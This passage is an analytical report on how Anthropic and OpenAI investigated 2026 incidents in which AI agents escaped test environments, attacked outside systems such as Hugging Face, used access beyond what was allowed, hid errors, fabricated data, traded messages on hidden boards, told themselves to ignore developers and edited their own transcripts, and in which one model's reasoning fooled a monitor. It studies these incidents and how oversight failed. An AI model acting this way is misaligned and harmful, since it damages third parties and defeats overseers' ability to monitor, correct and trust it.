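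Anthropic initially thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, saying it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what they had written. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

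The researchers reached this view by restarting a model partway through an incident, changing the evidence it saw and observing what it did next, which crash investigators cannot do. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A second model had originally stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The original outcome was partly luck, and a reviewer with only that record might easily have given the model too much credit.

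Reruns can also reduce hindsight bias, since researchers can count how often a model takes an action given the evidence it had at the time, instead of guessing. But a model may act differently in a reconstruction, and Anthropic is cautious about applying its results to the real world. In one reconstruction, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

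Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did, but missed a batch. Staff noticed the missing batch in August while assembling files for METR ahead of a possible outside investigation, which Anthropic and METR have since agreed to. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This is a slight concern because Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning could lead one type of automated monitor to classify an attack as harmless. It is somewhat reassuring that the wider search found all four known incidents again.

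The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the original three incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic had begun looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Causes and decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives more detail on how people had worked. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment instead of the several layers of protection it needed. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

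It also described trouble with its training environments, the tasks on which models practise. By spring 2026 the company was producing these faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

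Anthropic's admissions cover decisions as well as technical causes, but it did not explain why the reviewers dismissed the warnings. The reviewers may have been rushed, or the monitors may have raised so many false alarms that dismissing most of them made sense. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss. Whether this is the right remedy depends on how often the reviewers had been right to dismiss them, and Anthropic published no figure for that.

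Earlier judgements received even less attention. Anthropic had described both kinds of misbehaviour in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, but it still ran these tests without the usual cyber safeguards and with little else to stop a model that reached the internet. It had a good reason to switch the safeguards off, since the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. A post-mortem on the decision would establish who knew about the earlier misbehaviour and whether they considered it when they set up the tests.

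The remedies compare well with those that hospitals usually propose. Anthropic built a classifier, an automated filter, that blocks attempts to escape a test before they run. This would count as a strong action, while its advice to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt is a weak one.

Anthropic also tested several monitors against the incidents that had prompted them. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a set that checks transcripts afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack. Such tests are better evidence than a record that someone installed a monitor, though a monitor that catches a past failure may still miss the next one.

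Anthropic is less convincing about why the incidents were not more severe. It suspects that vetting its training environments prevented worse ones. To see what could happen without vetting, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, whereas Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause dangerous behaviour, but it cannot show how much the vetting helped, particularly since some faulty environments got through.

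### OpenAI's staff reporting channel

OpenAI set up its channel after outsiders revealed an incident that some of its employees already knew about. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring. Nolan (2026) wrote that unnamed employees had admitted knowing about the takeover for weeks and that OpenAI confirmed it only after the Reuters story. OpenAI replied that it had not considered the episode a security incident and had reported similar behaviour before, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

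On 16 September the company announced the new procedure in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* and Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works:

1. Any employee can flag a case and ask the company to consider publishing it.
2. Technical staff investigate what happened, what remains uncertain, whether publication is warranted and whether anyone outside OpenAI needs a private warning.
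3. OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice.
4. Employees who think that OpenAI should publish a case, but are overruled, can take it to senior leadership.

The deadlines should help. OpenAI acknowledged in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that it had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report or add them to the documents for a new model. But OpenAI's management controls every step. An airline's event review committee includes a regulator and usually a union member, while an OpenAI employee who is overruled can only appeal to someone higher up in the company. Letting employees appeal to the Safety and Security Committee would be an easy improvement.

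OpenAI published six reports with the announcement:

| Case | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Altered summaries | An unreleased model told its future self to ignore developers' messages; OpenAI found 27 affected summaries |
| Concealed mistakes | GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, tried to hide errors and invent missing data |
| Search for earnings figures | A model looked for other people's exposed access keys, then fabricated the figures |
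| Uploads for citations | Models put files on public websites without asking the user |
| Hidden message board | Models in separate training samples traded answers through an internal software repository |
| Shared workbook | Agents exchanged a file through public websites despite an instruction to use only local files |

The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not a complete list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs, so readers cannot use them to judge whether its models are improving.

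Each report is supposed to cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. This describes the model's conduct adequately but omits the assessment made beforehand. For the hidden message board, a post-mortem would establish who had assumed that the training samples were isolated, whether anyone had tested that assumption, and what the first person to see the messages did about them.

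OpenAI came closer to discussing its own judgement in its comments to Fried and Sabin. It attributed the incidents partly to security controls that were insufficient to catch them, and partly to models that had advanced faster than it could have predicted. If OpenAI had recorded how capable it expected its models to be by each date, a reviewer could find out whether its forecast was careless or merely unlucky.

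Staff may have no obvious channel for reporting an honest mistake. The new channel covers the behaviour of models, while a separate OpenAI policy on raising concerns covers misconduct, including breaches of the law and "intentional violations" of the company's AI safety policies. Neither was probably designed for cases such as an employee sincerely rating a risk too low. Aviation's voluntary reporting programmes were designed for such mistakes, and they protect the people who admit them.

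Confidentiality could also make employees less candid. About two weeks after the channel opened, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported three departures. According to The Wall Street Journal, the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not disclosed what the information was, so outsiders can't judge whether the company acted fairly. Even if it did, other employees may become more careful about what they put in writing.

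### What the law adds

The law requires companies to report some incidents, but a report to a regulator can be much narrower than a review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company plans to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework is OpenAI's interpretation of its own obligations, and companies have some incentive to interpret such obligations narrowly.

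California's act covers "critical safety incidents". OpenAI's response teams determine an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and the company assesses whether it must report it. Under the EU code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. These deadlines are better suited to a first notice than to a post-mortem.

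The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and the public does not see them. The German wiki incident, which led OpenAI to create its staff channel, did not fit neatly into any of these categories, so it might never have reached a European regulator.

After an investigation, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it has learned. This is the part of the process most like a post-mortem, but it is optional, and the framework does not specify who decides whether to hold one. OpenAI also assesses the framework at least once a year, but it does so to check whether the rules are adequate rather than whether staff applied them well.

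OpenAI describes another duty under the EU code that comes closer to a review. If an incident seriously undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks, the company will reassess the risks and update its report on the model. It must then decide whether the risks are acceptable now, but it could do so without examining why it accepted them before.

The same framework at least produces records that a reviewer could use after an incident. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The reviewer could check whether any of those conditions had arisen and whether anyone had been watching for them.

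### Could internal auditors do it?

An internal audit team that reports to the board could review a company's past safety assessments. Auditors usually check whether staff follow the rules, so the company would have to widen their task. The auditors could take a sample of assessments, including some after which nothing went wrong, and compare each with the evidence available at the time and with what happened later. At OpenAI the team could answer to the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic to the board or the trust.

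One difficulty is that few people understand these models well enough to judge an assessment, and many of them are already working on the next assessment. Taking them away could make the company less safe in the short run. A small team with the right to borrow specialists from unrelated projects would disrupt that work less.

Auditors' pay is a more awkward problem. OpenAI is preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat. An auditor who owned shares in such a company could lose a lot of money by publishing a damaging report shortly before the listing. The board would have to pay auditors in something other than shares, which might make it harder to recruit them from colleagues who own shares.

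AI companies also replace their models so often that a report might appear after the model it covers is gone. The report could still be useful, because different models can share the same failings. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and the three that it studied closely showed the same two failings to varying degrees. The auditors would also be examining the people and methods behind an assessment, which usually outlast the model.

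An audit team would also need protection from reorganisation, because reporting to the board would not keep it safe for long if executives could easily dissolve it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams before the dispute over Preparedness.

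## Who reviewed OpenAI's July 2026 incident, and how independently?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and brought in three researchers from two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI and the outside researchers both published reports on 26 August. The outside researchers gave a detailed and unflattering account of what the agents had done, but the terms of their work did not cover how OpenAI's staff had responded. The only account of that response in the August reports was a short one by OpenAI.

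### What OpenAI's staff decided

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, many of them without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI did not explain in the report whom the team told or what anyone decided to do. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had known about the internet access since late May. The internal team knew, but the people with the power to stop the work may never have heard about it.

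This was probably the best chance to prevent the incident, because the model that later did most of the damage was still in training. OpenAI found afterwards that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced such behaviour.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were misusing a shared software service, partly as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI's technical report mentions this advice in one sentence, without giving a reason, and the table of key events has no entry for that day. OpenAI's blog post summarising the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), omits the advice.

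The advice may still have been reasonable. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but responders apparently found evidence of this only on 5 July. Staff who monitor a large network presumably see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. A reviewer would need to know how many, and how serious they thought this one was. But the threshold for stopping should have been low, since staff can restart a test. If a break-in would do a thousand times as much damage as a day's delay, a day's pause that would prevent it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds one in a thousand.

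Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from tests launched from 7 July onwards and the agents escaped through a different weakness. But if someone had examined the message board more closely in June, they might have learned what the other team saw in May.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. When responders then discovered that agents had taken control of the service, they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July.

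OpenAI says that neither the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. That is plausible, but the on-call staff had identified the message board a little over a week earlier. Similarly, before the Davis-Besse incident, some NRC staff knew about the corrosion tests but most did not. A post-mortem would establish where the information stopped being passed on, who approved the restart and what they knew. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear.

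The logs also record something like a near miss on 6 July, after the rebuild, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. Anyone who noticed them could have concluded that the repair had worked, or that something was still trying to connect to outside addresses.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own research network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including security keys and credentials.

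The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI was quick to admit its involvement publicly, on 21 July, but Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually.

OpenAI might have noticed the incident sooner if it had monitored the models' written reasoning in these tests, as it already did in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. It had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. There was less reason to leave monitoring off, since monitoring a model need not lower its score.

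OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of failure.

The choice of test also deserves scrutiny. Its builders had said that some of the tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 were tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anyone who had counted the failures beforehand could have removed the most hopeless tasks or told the agents they could give up. It was much harder to foresee that agents stuck on a task would attack another company.

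### What OpenAI conceded

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it wrote "should" instead. With that word OpenAI came close to admitting a mistake, whereas "could" is true of almost any signal. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and escalated them had contributed to the incident. The only early signal it identified was the observation in late May.

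Most of the technical report concerns the agents, the network and the training. OpenAI left its staff's handling of the warnings largely to a separate review of its incident response, which was still under way in August. Separating the two allowed the company to publish the technical lessons about five weeks after it discovered its role, while other companies could still use them, but it also postponed the part likely to embarrass managers most.

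OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with some outside help. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with external advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement companies often use after a breach because it can help keep the investigators' work confidential in a lawsuit. In the technical report, OpenAI did not separate CrowdStrike's conclusions from its own, so readers cannot tell whether the two disagreed.

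Some of the remedies address the decision of 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June responders had confirmed that agents were misusing the service, so under this rule they would have been expected to pause it if someone had classed the alert as severe enough. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. This would count as a strong action by the standard used for hospital recommendations, because it doesn't depend on a tired engineer's judgement.

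### The terms of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, reviewed the incident with Ryan Greenblatt, who works for Redwood and was on contract to METR. They were much more independent in some respects than in others. OpenAI agreed from the start to let them describe the terms of their work in detail, and they do so in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

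| Kind of independence | Did they have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Yes | They did not answer to OpenAI's managers |
| Funding | Mostly | They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free computing credits |
| Staffing | Partly | All three came from outside, at OpenAI's invitation |
| Access to records and people | Partly | They saw a great deal, but only what OpenAI supplied |
| Choice of subjects | No | They agreed to seven questions and to dates that OpenAI set |
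| Control over publication | No | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The credits were worth about $400,000, but they are less worrying than a fee of that size because the investigators could spend them only on analysing the incident. OpenAI's control over access was a bigger constraint. The investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express.

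OpenAI first offered the reviewers two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, after they pointed out gaps in their data. Cotra told The New York Times that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days. For example, they had assumed that a term used throughout the message board referred to a phase of a project, but on the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

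The data improved as well. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test whether this was enough, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and checked their data for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity. Any outside reviewer who depends on the organisation for records could use a similar check.

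The reviewers could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of rerun Anthropic used to correct its first explanation of its own incidents.

Some gaps remained even in the period the researchers studied. For example, they did not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. A routine time limit may have stopped them. If a person did, a reviewer would want to know what that person had noticed a week before the alert that OpenAI acted on.

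### Using AI to read the transcripts

The researchers could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in full. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If a typical transcript held two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to finish it and about 65 working years to read them all.

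They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents doing the reading often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second AI agent check the analysis, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. In the article republished by The Indian Express, Wijk described the AI analysis as above all "very credulous".

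One analysis also mistakenly left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Estimates depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts under a strict definition, while earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%.

The researchers admitted that their method would not have protected them from an analysis model that deliberately misled them. They saw no sign that it had, but were not confident they would have noticed. They spot-checked what they could, and argued that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time without AI. That is true, but the time limit was one of OpenAI's terms. With a few more weeks, they could have read a random sample closely and measured how often the AI's summaries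 were wrong. Using another company's model for some checks would also have helped, because it would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

The agents had also interfered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts did not fully match what the agent had done. All the mismatches the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and they thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the message board in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out. Agents had gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. Because the agents under investigation were able to edit their own records, investigators need a copy that the agents cannot reach.

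### The questions they could not ask

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Those dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July, but much less for a study of why nobody stopped it, because they exclude the team's observation in May and the alert of 19 July.

None of the seven questions covered the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July, although both fell within the dates. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was useful, but it also directs some attention towards the people outside OpenAI who had built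 the test.

The terms of the outside review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The reviewers could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail without judging any decision by an OpenAI employee.

The researchers also had limited control over what they published. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. The researchers stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, though readers have to take this on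 trust.

OpenAI also commented on the researchers' drafts, and they made changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response. But the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to correct it, and their terms did not include checking its claims.

The reviewers disclosed in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

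Few reviewers are this candid about their incentives. The experiments on auditors suggest some caution about the second half of the statement, since people with a conflict of interest tend to believe their own biased judgements. Still, the researchers reported damaging findings, including that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In the few cases they found where an agent considered alerting a human, it did not do so. Any bias is more likely to have softened the tone or affected what the researchers chose to pursue than to have changed facts of this kind.

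### What the outsiders added

In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. This differed from early coverage, such as The Decoder's, which described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, and from OpenAI's account in August, which still emphasised the search for solutions.

The researchers based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI analysis found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It rated the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's blog post partly supports them, since it describes agents that already had the right answer but carried on because they believed the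 scorer would reject it. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This difference affects which remedy is likely to work. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them. It might help more to tell agents plainly how the scorer works, or to reward them for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report impossible tasks.

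### Criticism of the terms

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told The New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His complaint is more telling because Redwood took part in the investigation, which gave him an interest in presenting it as a success and in being invited back.

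OpenAI described the break-in to its own systems in its technical report and said it was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. That may be why OpenAI kept the subject out of the outside investigation. But agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster, and outsiders had no way to test OpenAI's account of how far the agents got.

Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the restrictions themselves. She pointed out that outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also want to protect intellectual property. Her comparison is fair on secrecy, and the NTSB gives companies a formal role in its investigations without letting them choose the questions. But the NTSB has legal powers, whereas METR and Redwood could only accept OpenAI's terms,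 negotiate or decline.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, overstated the case when he complained that the company faced no oversight or requirements at all, since California and the EU have reporting rules. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, wants mandatory reporting of such incidents and containment failures. He has also asked to co-sponsor a bill that would create a framework for independent oversight.

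OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent, and the researchers agreed. OpenAI also said it would use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations. The researchers described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and OpenAI twice gave them more time and data when they asked. Without the invitation, there would have been no outside account of the agents' reasoning. But the precedent is weak in one sense, because another company could follow it exactly without revealing any of its managers' decisions.

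### Investigations after an incident and assessors already inside

METR published its own proposal for root-cause investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The investigators got some of the evidence METR had wanted. They received the transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not investigate the training.

Three of the proposal's questions were missing from the agreed list:

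- Was the misbehaviour part of a broader pattern?
- Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could the company correct it?

These questions matter most for predicting the next incident. OpenAI studied the third question itself and published some results, including charts of how misbehaviour rose during training. An outsider could have checked whether OpenAI had chosen representative training runs. METR's full list mostly covers why the agents behaved as they did, so investigators would also need to ask who received each warning and why work continued.

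Embedded assessors could help with this because they are already inside the company when something goes wrong. An assessor who had seen the message board in late May could have recorded what staff believed at the time, before anyone knew the outcome, which would be much better evidence than interviews in August.

The announced arrangements may not provide it. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research may speak with, so the assessors may never meet the on-call engineer who advised against stopping a test. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture will be a closer financial tie than METR had with OpenAI. The reform that made auditors more truthful in the Gujarat audit trial removed that kind of tie. In other respects, an assessor with a permanent place in the company could do better than METR did in six days, especially if its contract lets it choose its own questions and keep copies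 of what it finds.

Employees also need to know what they may tell an outside investigator, especially after the departure of the three researchers whom OpenAI accused of mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting such material, particularly details that would help an attacker. But an investigator depends on staff to explain what the documents leave out, and they will hesitate if they might lose their jobs for a helpful answer. A company could reduce this problem by signing an agreement, before the first interview, that lists the subjects employees may discuss and bars the company from punishing them for doing so.
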